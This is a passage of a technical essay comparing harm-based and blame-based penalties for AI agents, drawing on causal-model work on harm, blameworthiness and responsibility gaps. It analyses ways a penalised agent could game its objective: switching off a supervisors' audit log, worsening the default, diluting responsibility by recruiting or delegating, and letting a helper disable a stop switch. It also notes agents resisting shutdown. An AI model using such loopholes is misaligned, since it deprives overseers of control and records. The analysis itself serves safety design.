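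A designer can also excuse Bob by leaving the sacrifice off the list of available actions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar choice in their account of intention. If someone acts with a gun to their head, a modeller can treat the act as the only feasible one, which makes it unintended, or include refusing and being shot as an option, which makes it intended. The same choice affects blameworthiness, because an agent with no alternatives has no blame.

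Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a default for praise but not for blame. Comparing an act with every possible alternative would give absurd results for praise. For example, Bob could have shot Tom, but it would be strange to praise him for not doing so. They therefore compare a praiseworthy act with the standard or expected thing to do, which is usually to do nothing. They also give more praise when the agent gives up or risks more, such as their own life.

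### Losses outside the designated outcome

The two penalties also differ in scope. The harm formula includes every loss in a person's overall utility, whereas blame concerns only φ.

Suppose a disease kills 10% of untreated patients and the rest recover fully. A treatment saves everyone but leaves them blind. Let utility be 1 for full recovery, 0.5 for blindness and 0 for death. The expected utility is 0.9 without treatment and 0.5 with it.

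If φ is death, leaving patients untreated has a blameworthiness of 0.1 and treating them has none. The blame-penalised scores are 0.9 − 0.1μ for no treatment and 0.5 for treatment, so when μ is above 4 the agent treats, blinding 100 people to save ten. When the default is no treatment, the harm-penalised agent never treats, because 90% of patients would lose half their utility, an expected harm of 0.45.

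The designer could change φ to "the patient dies or goes blind". Treatment would then have a blameworthiness of 0.9, and the agent would leave patients untreated at every μ. But the penalty would count blindness as heavily as death and would still leave out losses the designer hadn't thought of, such as deafness.

In other cases, an outcome matters although nobody is worse off. Suppose an AI agent can save its user $5 by switching off the log that supervisors use to check its work, and the agent knows that nothing will go wrong while the log is off. Switching it off does no harm, so the harm-penalised agent switches it off at every λ. If φ is a gap in the log, switching it off has a blameworthiness of 1, and the blame-penalised agent leaves it on whenever μ is above $5.

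A designer could make the gap in the log count as harm by including the supervisors' preference for a complete log in the utility function. The difference in scope therefore depends partly on whose preferences the utility function covers. A harm penalty needs a full account of what matters to the people affected, while a blame penalty can protect a single safeguard without one.

### Shifting the default

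So far, the default and the alternatives have been fixed. Over several steps, an agent can change both.

Researchers have studied this problem for impact penalties, which lower an agent's reward according to how far the world departs from a baseline state. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the adjusted reward as the ordinary reward minus λ times the distance between the actual state and the baseline. There are three common baselines:

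- **The starting state.** The agent gets a penalty for changes that other people make, so it has a reason to undo them. *Low impact agency* (2023) calls this the interference problem.
- **Initial inaction.** The baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The baseline is the state that would follow if the agent did nothing from now on, given everything it has already done.

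Using initial inaction as the comparison point can lead an agent to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so after collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its impact penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

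Stepwise inaction removes this reason to put the vase back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it so that inaction is never penalised, and penalises only changes for the worse, as the harm formula does. Richens and colleagues sketch a sequential version of harm that also applies the default action from the patient's current state.

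However, stepwise comparisons let an agent lower its penalty by making the default worse. Suppose again that treatment 1 is out of stock. The agent can first give the patient another drug, whose only effect is to remove any ability to survive the disease untreated. If it gives treatment 2 the next day, no one is worse off than under the default, because every untreated patient would now die. Treatment 2 still kills the 10% of patients who would have lived if the agent had given them neither drug. Without discounting, the agent's total score is 0.8, compared with 0.8 − 0.1λ for giving treatment 2 straight away. The agent therefore scores higher at every positive λ if it first makes the patient dependent on treatment.

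Measuring harm against initial inaction would count those deaths. But suppose an agent pulls a drowning man out of a river and then kills him. He is no worse off than if the agent had never acted, so the formula gives a harm of zero and adds no penalty, though his death still lowers the agent's expected utility.

Stepwise inaction can also remove an agent's good reasons to offset the effects of its actions. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase. If the penalty includes predicted future effects, the agent receives the full penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door.

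*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests using initial inaction as the baseline and relying on the task reward to protect the task's intended results. For example, the agent could keep earning a reward while the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that still earns rewards after finishing its task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and that designers need a new baseline.

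Doing nothing may not be safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its AI driver does nothing. If that is the default, the driver receives no harm penalty for causing an equally bad crash. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests a better default, such as following the road, but acknowledges that it is hard to define one that works for every task.

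A harm-penalised agent may also have too strong a reason to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues explain that in a chaotic environment, even ordinary actions can lead to a very different state from inaction, so an impact penalty discourages almost all of them. The harm formula can have a similar effect if the designer adds up harm over everyone affected. Suppose a delivery robot's trip slightly alters the traffic, so that ten people are injured in accidents that day instead of ten others. The robot has harmed ten people and benefited ten others equally. Its expected utility is unchanged, but it incurs a penalty for ten injuries, and it could have avoided that penalty by not making the trip. If φ is "at least ten people are injured", the robot incurs no blame for the trip.

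### Shifting the alternatives

A blame-penalised agent could try to get rid of its better alternatives. If it throws away the drugs before a patient arrives, it has no treatment to offer. At that point, doing nothing has a blameworthiness of 0, because no available action would make the patient less likely to die. The agent could also reduce its blame by making the better alternative more expensive.

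Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that their framework can apply to whole strategies instead of single actions. If the designer assesses the agent's strategy from the beginning, one alternative is to keep the drugs and use them. Throwing them away then raises the probability of death from 0.2 to 0.5 and has a blameworthiness of 0.3. The framework also correctly holds the agent fully to blame for the drowning man's death, because the agent could have rescued him and left him alone. This works only if the designer includes the relevant strategies and gives the agent reasonable probabilities for their results.

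If the default is whatever people regard as standard practice, an agent can also affect it without acting on any particular patient. Beckers and colleagues describe an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what would have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. If a designer accepted the hospital's argument and made the agent's own policy the default, the agent's expected harm would be zero whatever that policy was.

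## Outcomes another agent would have brought about anyway

A thief sometimes steals goods that somebody else would have stolen anyway. The victim is then no worse off than if the thief had done nothing, and doing nothing would not have made the loss any less likely. Some versions of the harm and blame penalties still apply in such cases and others do not, so the choice of version can matter more than the choice between harm and blame.

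*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) distinguishes two patterns in which removing one cause leaves the outcome unchanged. In pre-emption, one of two sufficient causes produces the outcome and stops the other from doing so. In overdetermination, several sufficient causes operate together, as when two people fire fatal shots at the same moment.

### Pre-emption

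Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Richens and colleagues make Eve certain to act, but suppose instead that she would have done so with probability q. Let Bob's utility be 1 with the clubs and 0 without them, let the default be that Alice leaves him alone, and let φ be the loss of the clubs. If leaving Bob alone has no cost, the measures for robbing him are:

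- **Total expected harm: 1 − q.** This is the probability that Bob would have kept his clubs under the default.
- **Degree of blameworthiness: 1 − q.** The probability of φ is 1 if Alice robs Bob and q if she doesn't.
- **Path-specific harm: 1.** The analyst holds Eve's action at its actual value, which is that she did not rob Bob. Without Alice's robbery, Bob then keeps his clubs.
- **Expected responsibility: 1.** With Eve's action held at its actual value, the loss depends on Alice. No fact has to change, so k is 0 and her responsibility is 1, however likely Eve was to act.

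Total harm and blameworthiness are lower to the extent that another agent would have brought about the outcome anyway, while path-specific harm and expected responsibility are unaffected. The main difference is therefore within each family of measures rather than between the two families.

The split affects what an agent does. Suppose Alice values the clubs at 0.5 and considers only that gain and her penalty. To stop her, the weight on the penalty must exceed the following:

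| Probability that Eve would rob Bob | Total harm or blameworthiness | Path-specific harm or expected responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | No weight is enough | 0.5 |

The excuse is weaker if Eve is under the same penalty. If Eve is the last person who could rob Bob, nobody would do it in her place, so her total harm for robbing him would be 1. If she also values the clubs at 0.5, any weight above 0.5 stops her. If Alice knows this, she has to set q to 0 and faces the full penalty too. The same reasoning applies to a queue of any length, working backwards from the last person. Alice can use the excuse only if she believes somebody behind her is less restrained than she is.

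The backup cause can also be a circumstance, such as bad credit. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a bank that refuses a woman a loan because of her gender, without checking her credit. Her credit was bad and she would not have got the loan anyway, so the total harm of the discrimination is zero. If we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, the refusal depends on her gender, and the path-specific harm is the full value of the loan.

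Alice's expected responsibility depends on whether the modeller allows an unrealistic combination in which Alice leaves Bob alone and Eve, who is ready to rob him, does nothing. The same is true of Suzy's throw in Chockler and Halpern's example. If the modeller rules out that combination but can change a separate variable for Eve's readiness, Alice's responsibility is 1/2 whenever Eve is ready, and her expected responsibility is 1 − q/2. If Eve's readiness is a background fact that the modeller can't change, Alice's expected responsibility falls to 1 − q, the same as her blameworthiness.

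Actual causation can also assign too much responsibility. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had swum out, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The default action is a rescue attempt, since the officer has a duty to make one. The total harm is zero because the soldier dies either way, and the harm is also zero when both sharpshooters' actions are held fixed.

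The definition of actual cause lets an analyst hold only some of the facts fixed. If the sharpshooter who did not fire still does not fire, and the one who fired would not have done so after a rescue, then a rescue saves the soldier. The officer's responsibility is therefore 1 for a death he could not have prevented. Path-specific harm avoids this result only if the analyst chooses the right paths.

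### Preventing something worse

Richens and colleagues also discuss two stories in which Alice's act prevents something worse. In the first, Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1 from him. Eve was about to steal both dollars, but she can't once somebody else has robbed him. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and is going to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly.

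The two stories have the same causal model, although most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. Bob's outcome is 2 if nobody acts, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve does, and Alice's act prevents Eve's. In both stories, the total harm of Alice's act is 0 and its total benefit is 1, but the harm is 1 if one holds Eve's action fixed at doing nothing.

No formula that uses only the model and the utilities can distinguish the stories. Richens and colleagues conclude that which causal routes to count depends on the question being asked. For the thief, they ask how harmful the robbery was apart from its effect on Eve, so they hold Eve's action fixed. For the shooter, they count every route, because Alice fired to prevent the torture. They think there is no single answer to whether Alice harmed Bob.

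But as with the default, a designer has to choose the routes before the agent acts. Suppose the objective is Bob's expected utility minus λ times the path-specific harm. If the designer always holds other agents' actions fixed, acting scores 1 − λ and doing nothing scores 0. When λ is above 1, the agent lets Bob be tortured to death in one case and lets him lose $2 instead of $1 in the other. If the designer always uses total harm instead, the agent shoots Bob in the first case and robs him in the second, whatever the value of λ.

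One could match the intuitive verdicts with a rule based on the agent's reasons, which counts effects through Eve only if Alice would not have acted without them. The shooter would not have fired at a man in no danger, whereas the thief would have stolen the dollar anyway. But a penalised agent's reasons depend partly on the penalty. If λ is high enough to cancel the gain from stealing, the agent's only reason to rob Bob is to save him a dollar. The rule would then exempt the robbery from the penalty, and the gain would again be a reason to steal.

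The blame measures don't distinguish the two stories either. If φ is "Bob loses money" in the first and "Bob dies" in the second, Alice's blameworthiness for acting is 0 in both, because φ happens whatever she does, and her expected responsibility is 1 in both. If φ is instead the worse result (losing both dollars or dying in pain), her blameworthiness for doing nothing is 1, so the blame penalty favours robbing Bob.

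Blameworthiness distinguishes the two cases better if the model includes more of Alice's options. As the thief, she could presumably have warned Bob, who would then have kept both dollars, but as the shooter she had no way to save him. With the warning as a free alternative, stealing the dollar has a blameworthiness of 1 for "Bob loses money", while shooting Bob still has a blameworthiness of 0 for "Bob dies". Total harm remains 0 for both if the default is to do nothing. Comparing with the best alternative is an advantage here, because the thief's excuse holds only if the option of warning Bob is left out.

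### Simultaneous causes

If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and each is certain that the other will fire, each has a blameworthiness of 0 and an expected responsibility of 1/2. The total harm of each shot is also 0.

Path-specific harm, under which Alice's excuse failed, is also 0 here, because the other assassin's action is held at its actual value, so he still fires. If each assassin is unsure whether the other will fire and assigns it probability r, expected responsibility is 1 − r/2 and the other three measures are 1 − r.

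A vote won by a wide margin has the same structure. Suppose that electing a candidate costs somebody one unit of utility, and that each voter knows how the others will vote. The measures for each agent are:

| Agent | Total harm | Path-specific harm | Blameworthiness | Expected responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, with Eve certain to act | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each assassin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
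| Each winning voter, 6–5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each winning voter, 11–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

The two assassins' harm is 1 if they are treated as a single agent whose default is that neither fires. The eleven voters' harm is also 1 if they are treated as a single agent. A group's harm can therefore be above zero even when each member's is zero. Expected responsibility keeps each individual's penalty above zero, but the penalties don't add up to a fixed total. They sum to 1 for the assassins, 6 for the 6–5 vote and 11/6 for the 11–0 vote.

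A little uncertainty barely changes this. Suppose a voter thinks that each of the ten others has a 90% chance of voting yes, independently. The probability that exactly five of them do, so that one more yes decides the result, is about 0.0015. The voter's total expected harm and blameworthiness for voting yes both equal this probability. The voter's expected responsibility is about 0.21.

The excuse is also harder to remove here than it was for Alice and Eve. If eleven copies of an AI agent vote at the same time and each expects the others to vote yes, none of them incurs a penalty for total harm or blameworthiness, however heavily it is weighted. Even a small gain from voting yes will then lead all eleven to do so, as each expected. Because nobody votes last, nobody is left without an excuse, as the last agent in a queue would be.

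*HANSARD* (2026) is a design for investigating harm by groups of AI agents. An investigator replays the recorded events with one agent suppressed and lets the others compensate. If the agents are redundant, suppressing any one of them makes almost no difference, so somebody could hide responsibility for an act by spreading it over several agents. *HANSARD* calls this the laundering problem.

The proposed remedy compares the harm removed by suppressing the whole group with the harm removed by suppressing one agent at a time. A result near 1 means that no agent was decisive by itself. A result of 0 or less means the opposite, as in a chain where every agent's step was necessary. This comparison reveals the laundering but doesn't measure each agent's part in the harm, so it could not serve as an individual penalty without a further rule for dividing it.

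### Recruiting others to dilute responsibility

An agent can create overdetermination deliberately. Suppose an assassin recruits another, who would not otherwise have been involved, and they fire together. The recruit is certain to fire once recruited. The measures for the first assassin are:

| Measure | Shooting alone | The final shot, after recruiting | Recruiting and shooting as one course of action |
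|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Path-specific harm, with the recruit's shot held fixed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blameworthiness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Recruiting lowers every measure if only the final shot is assessed. With nine recruits, the first assassin's expected responsibility for that shot would be only 1/10, if the model takes the recruiting as given. Even if the recruiting is assessed as a separate step, the harm is 0 at both steps, because the assassin is going to shoot anyway and recruiting somebody else leaves the victim no worse off.

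Three of the measures return to 1 if the designer assesses the whole course of action, because the victim would have lived if the assassin had neither recruited nor fired. Path-specific harm remains 0 because it holds the recruit's shot fixed, even though the assassin arranged it. Ignoring effects through other agents therefore removes Alice's excuse but lets an agent escape the penalty by recruiting an accomplice. The same problem arises in simple delegation, where the agent takes no direct part in the final act.

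Even at the last moment, recruiting lowers the assassin's blameworthiness for shooting only if he can't call the recruit off. If he can, he could save the victim by holding fire and stopping the recruit, so his blameworthiness is 1 again.

### Group blameworthiness

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) start with a hundred fishermen who share a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. Each fisherman's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0, because each expected the fish to die out regardless of what they did. But the group is clearly to blame if its members could easily have coordinated.

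They therefore compare the situation as it stands with one the group could have brought about by coordinating. For a group G, the degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

gb = max{0, P₁(φ) − P₂(φ)} · [N − max{0, c₂(G) − c₁(G)}] / N.

P₁ is the probability of φ without the coordination, and P₂ is the probability with it. The group's expected costs in the two cases are c₁(G) and c₂(G), which include the effort of coordinating and the actions that follow. N again sets how much cost matters. The group's degree of blameworthiness is the largest value over all the alternatives it could bring about. If the fishermen have no common language, coordinating them may cost nearly N, and the group's blame is then close to 0. If they could agree on a system of fines at little cost, the group's blame may be close to 1.

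Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, which also appears in Mu and Najib's measure. They require that the shares add up to the whole group's blame and not depend on the members' names. They also require that if an agent contributes at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another, its share in the first be at least as large as in the second. The Shapley value is the only division that meets these conditions.

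For their main example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that all of them want passed. Five vote no, perhaps to please their constituents, and the bill fails. One of the five had thought that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that any n members could put pressure on their colleagues at a cost of 100n, which would raise everybody else's chance by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost 2,000. The first row of the table gives her results, and each of the other rows changes one detail:

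| Member | Group's blameworthiness | Member's share |
|---|---|---|
| Votes no, with the beliefs above | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Pressure costs 150n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| The others start with a 40% chance | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Setting N to 5,000, as the published figures imply, reproduces the first row. If all seven apply pressure, the probability that the bill fails drops from 0.456 to 0.002. The cost is 700, so the group's blameworthiness is 0.453 × 0.86 = 0.390.

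Sharing can also reduce an individual's blame. By the same calculation, the member in the first row would have a degree of blameworthiness of 0.196 for failing to change her vote and apply pressure by herself, well over twice her share of the group's blame. A designer who replaced individual blameworthiness with these shares would reduce the penalty for an agent that could have done a lot alone.

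The member who votes yes still has a share of 0.022, because she could have pressed her colleagues to vote yes too. Penalising an agent for its share would therefore give it a reason to influence others, which may be unwelcome in an AI agent meant to keep to its own task.

For simultaneous causes, however, the shares assign each agent blame that individual blameworthiness doesn't. If coordination is free, the two assassins have a share of 1/2 each and the voters in the 11–0 election have 1/11 each. If all the fishermen overfish, each has a share of 1/100, and a fisherman who stopped would have none. A μ more than 100 times what each gains by overfishing could therefore stop them. The share shrinks as the group grows, so a fixed μ gives less protection in larger groups.

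Mu and Najib's measure gives the assassins and the voters the same shares by a different calculation. It assumes that everyone outside the group being considered does their best to prevent φ, so each assassin's shot alone raises the probability of death from 0 to 1. Alice's robbery is enough to guarantee Bob's loss, and so is Eve's plan to rob him if Alice doesn't. Each therefore has a responsibility of 1/2, which is an odd result because Eve took nothing.

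The recruited assassin has the opposite problem. He plans to fire only if somebody recruits him, and that plan guarantees nothing by itself, so his responsibility is 0 and the recruiter's is 1. Treating recruiting and shooting as one strategy prevents the recruiter from diluting his own responsibility, but on this measure it also excuses the recruited assassin, who fired the other fatal shot.

### Responsibility gaps and diffusion

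A designer can also change the order in which agents decide. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) studies agents that act in turn, each knowing what earlier agents have done. An agent is responsible for a forbidden outcome if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever later agents did. A mechanism has a responsibility gap if the outcome can happen with no agent responsible, and diffusion if more than one agent can be responsible at once.

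In one example, a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles will be disqualified unless Ann's costume matches at least one of the men's. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose independently, none of them can guarantee a match, so no one is responsible for a disqualification and there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible for a mismatch, because she can always match one of the men.

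*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) likewise considers simultaneous choice probably the worst option for enforcing individual responsibility in a case of three polluting factories. But choosing in order doesn't always help. In many American states, a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board decides first and refuses. The board could not have guaranteed that the governor would agree, and the governor can't overrule the board, so neither is responsible for the execution. The same is true if the governor decides first and refuses.

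This gap comes partly from requiring a guarantee. If the board thought there was a 0.7 probability that the governor would grant clemency, its degree of blameworthiness for refusing would be 0.7. On that measure, the board is completely blameless only if it was certain the governor would refuse.

Two results suggest that removing responsibility gaps or diffusion can require concentrating power. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that a mechanism of the kind it studies has no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every possible course of events reaches a point where one agent, not necessarily the same one each time, can settle the decision alone. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that any mechanism without diffusion must also be an elected dictatorship, and that with only two agents it must be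 an ordinary dictatorship.

Jiang and Naumov reply that such conclusions apply only to particular classes of mechanism, and that many non-trivial mechanisms have neither gaps nor diffusion. However, these mechanisms are difficult to find. Jiang and Naumov show that, for mechanisms described by logical formulas, checking for diffusion is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and checking for gaps is complete for the third.

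When no agent is responsible for an outcome, an agent may still be responsible for that gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, describe two factories that can each dump enough pollutant to kill all the fish in a river. Factory A decides first and dumps its pollutant. A could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because factory B might have dumped its own, and B can no longer save them, so neither is responsible for the deaths. But if A had held back, B would have been responsible for any deaths. A is therefore responsible for the gap, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility.

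They prove that if n agents each act once in a fixed sequence, going up to the nth order always identifies at least one agent. Checking whether a lower order is enough becomes harder as that order increases.

Under second-order responsibility, factory A cannot excuse itself on the grounds that B would have killed the fish anyway, even if A was certain of it. But this does not deter B, because once A has dumped its pollutant, B can dump its own without being responsible at any order. By contrast, if both loads reached the fish together, B's degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure would be 1/2.

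## Outcomes brought about through another agent

When Alice robs Bob before Eve can, Alice has the excuse that Eve would have robbed him anyway. When an AI agent gives a job to a helper and the helper does damage, the damage happens through the helper. A rule that removes Alice's excuse can give the AI agent an excuse for the damage its helper does.

### The stop-switch example

The following example is a construction, not a case from the literature. An AI agent has a task to do, and its supervisors have a stop switch that shuts it down. The designated outcome φ is that somebody disables the switch. The agent has three options:

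- **Work alone.** This is the default. The agent ignores the switch, and an outsider disables it with probability 0.2.
- **Delegate.** The agent gives the task to a helper, another AI system, whose presence keeps the outsider away. The helper disables the switch with probability 0.2.
- **Guard.** The agent does the task and watches the switch, which lowers the probability of φ to 0.05.

Let the supervisors' utility be 1 if the switch works and 0 if it doesn't, and leave costs out of the blame measure.

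| Action | Probability of φ | Degree of blameworthiness | Possible range of expected harm | Expected harm if the events are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Delegate | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Guard | 0.05 | 0 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.04 |

Guarding is the best alternative to the other two actions, so each of them has a blameworthiness of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure takes other people's behaviour as given, so the result is the same whether the danger comes from an outsider the agent ignored or a helper the agent chose.

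The harm of delegating is the probability that the helper disables a switch the outsider would have left alone. If the helper and the outsider act independently, this is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The harm is 0 if both would act on exactly the same occasions, such as whenever the supervisors are about to stop the task, and 0.2 if they would never act on the same occasion. Records of many runs under each option would look the same in all three cases.

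Guarding does no harm if it fails only when the outsider gets past the agent, because the outsider would have disabled the switch anyway. The harm is 0.05 if guarding fails only when the agent accidentally breaks a switch that the outsider would have left alone.

Now suppose that the agent's own utility covers only the task, that delegating saves it 0.03 and that guarding costs it 0.03. With independent events, the scores relative to working alone without a penalty are:

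| Action | Harm-penalised score | Blame-penalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0 | −0.15μ |
| Delegate | 0.03 − 0.16λ | 0.03 − 0.15μ |
| Guard | −0.03 − 0.04λ | −0.03 |

The harm-penalised agent works alone when λ is above about 0.19, and it never guards the switch. The blame-penalised agent delegates if μ is below 0.4 and guards the switch if μ is above 0.4, but it never works alone.

Adding the supervisors' utility to the agent's own gives the harm-penalised agent a reason to guard, but only while λ is below 3. Above that, the small chance of harm from guarding outweighs the large reduction in risk, and the agent goes back to working alone.

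The harm penalty suits a designer who wants the agent not to contribute to disabling the switch but doesn't need it to police other people. A designer who needs the switch to keep working needs the agent to guard it. Measuring blameworthiness against the default alone would not suit the first designer, because delegating would then have a blameworthiness of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The subtraction hides the fact that one danger has replaced another.

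### Whether an omission counts as a cause

A measure based on actual causation can agree with either ranking. It depends on whether failing to guard the switch counts as causing φ.

Suppose the outsider disables the switch while the agent works alone. Halpern's definition of actual cause concerns the values of variables and doesn't distinguish acts from omissions. The modeller can therefore change "work alone" to "delegate", which keeps the outsider away, and hold fixed the fact that no helper touched the switch. The switch then survives, so working alone was a cause of φ. The same reasoning applies whenever delegating or guarding ends with a disabled switch. If guarding fails only when the outsider gets past the agent, the expected responsibility for each action is:

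| Action | Omissions count as causes | Omissions do not count |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.2 | 0 |
| Delegate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Guard | 0.05 | 0 |

The measure gives the same order as blameworthiness when it includes omissions. Otherwise, it behaves like the harm penalty and singles out delegating. It also gives delegating the full 0.2 however often the outsider would have disabled the switch, whereas the harm could range from 0 to 0.2.

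For a blame measure to ignore omissions, the designer has to define them. The obvious way is to choose a default action and treat taking it as doing nothing. Choosing that default requires the same moral judgment as choosing the default in the harm formula.

Richens and colleagues use a variant of the golf-club story to argue against counting omissions. Alice keeps a golf club that she has no obligation to give Bob. Unknown to her, Eve is planning to rob Bob and would not dare if he were holding a club. Eve robs him. The robbery depends on Alice's choice, but Richens and colleagues think that she only failed to benefit Bob. Their formula gives a harm of zero when keeping the club is the default.

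Alice's blameworthiness is 0 because she gave no weight to the possibility of a robbery. If she had known Eve's plan and could have handed over the club without any downside, her blameworthiness for the robbery would be 1, while the harm would still be 0. She would then be in the same position as an agent that knows about the outsider and leaves the switch unguarded.

### Why excluding other agents' actions fails

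Path-specific harm removes Alice's excuse by excluding the causal routes that pass through other agents' actions. Applied to delegation, it goes as follows:

1. The agent delegates, the outsider stays away and the helper disables the switch.
2. The analyst holds the outsider's and the helper's actions at their actual values.
3. The analyst changes the agent's action to working alone.
4. The switch is still disabled, because the helper's action has not changed. The harm is 0.

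The result is 0 in every run, so the expected path-specific harm of delegating is 0 too. An agent that saves 0.03 by delegating will do so at any λ, even if the helper is certain to disable the switch.

In both cases, the analyst holds the other agent's action fixed at its actual value. Eve did not rob Bob, so holding her action fixed leaves Alice as the only threat to his clubs. But the helper disabled the switch, so holding its action fixed makes it look as if the damage would have happened whatever the agent did.

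Enabling works in the same way. Suppose the agent gives the outsider a password for convenience, and this raises the probability of φ from 0.2 to 0.5. If the password never stops an outsider who would otherwise have succeeded, the total harm is 0.3. The blameworthiness is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The path-specific harm is 0, because the outsider's action lies between the password and the switch.

The loophole is narrower if the helper is subject to the same penalty. If the switch would otherwise have worked, disabling it directly has a path-specific harm of 1, so a helper with a high enough λ would refuse. But the helper could pass the job to a third agent without incurring a penalty, and the third could do the same. The chain ends only when it reaches an agent that is willing to act or has nobody left to ask.

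### Possible repairs

A narrower rule would ignore only what other agents would have done unprompted. If another agent would have caused the loss under the default, the analyst holds that agent's action at its actual value. Otherwise, the analyst resets the action to what it would have been under the default.

This rule handles both the robbery and the stop switch correctly. Eve would have robbed Bob without prompting, so her action stays fixed and Alice's harm is 1. For the stop switch, the outsider stays away in the comparison and the helper is no longer involved, so the switch stays enabled and the harm of delegating is 0.2. This is the probability that the helper disables the switch, so one could estimate it in a trial without knowing how the helper's behaviour relates to the outsider's.

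A simpler fix is to calculate both total harm and path-specific harm and penalise the larger. The next table compares the rules, assuming that Eve is certain to act and the recruited assassin is certain to fire. In the fifth case, Alice pays Eve to rob Bob of his clubs and bring them to her, although Eve would have robbed him anyway.

| Case | Total harm | No routes through others | Ignoring only unprompted acts | Larger of the first two |
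|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice robs Bob before Eve can | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent delegates to the helper | 0.16 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| An assassin recruits another and both fire | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice shoots Bob to spare him torture | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice pays Eve to rob Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both repairs close the gap in the cases of the helper and the recruited assassin. They also penalise the merciful shooter, as does excluding every route through other agents.

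Another weakness is that an agent could avoid the penalty by hiring whoever was going to do the damage anyway. Suppose Alice values Bob's clubs at 0.5 and Eve charges 0.1 for them. Alice scores 0.5 − λ under either repair if she robs Bob herself, but 0.4 at every λ if she pays Eve. Bob loses his clubs to a robber either way. Penalising blame doesn't prevent this, because the probability that Bob loses his clubs is 1 whether or not Alice pays Eve.

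The designer could instead treat helpers under the agent's control as parts of the agent. The route through the helper then counts as direct, and delegating has a harm of 0.2 if the outsider's action is held fixed. This suits copies of the agent and software tools that carry out its instructions. But the agent doesn't control the outsider with the password, so giving away the password would still have a harm of 0, and the agent would have a reason to give outsiders access instead of instructing helpers.

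Richens and colleagues suggest a lower λ for harm that passes through other agents, which would also reward delegation. Suppose λ is 10 for direct harm and 1 for harm through others. If the agent does a job itself with a 0.02 risk of breaking the switch, its expected penalty is 0.2. If it delegates the job to a helper with a 0.1 risk, its expected penalty is 0.1. The agent would accept a helper up to ten times as likely as itself to break the switch.

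Total harm is the safest of these options for delegation, provided the designer can estimate what would have happened under the default. But it still excuses Alice when Eve is waiting to rob Bob. No repair tested here gives the right result in all five cases.

### When others repair the damage

Other people sometimes respond to an agent's act by undoing its effects. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Bob has $1, and Alice hacks into his credit card and steals $K. Eve takes pity on him and gives him $K. Bob ends up with $1, just as he would have if Alice had left him alone, so the total harm is zero.

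Richens and colleagues argue that one agent's good deed should not by default cancel the harm another agent did. People might want to punish Alice in proportion to the theft and reward Eve for her gift. Richens and colleagues therefore hold Eve's gift fixed when they consider what would have happened without the theft. Bob would then have had 1 + K dollars, so the path-specific harm is K.

The rule that ignores only unprompted acts gives the wrong answer here. Eve gave Bob the money because of the theft, so under the default she gives him nothing and the harm is again zero. The helper and Eve both act only because of what the agent did, so if the rule counts the helper's damage, it also counts Eve's repair. Penalising the larger of total and path-specific harm avoids this problem and gives K.

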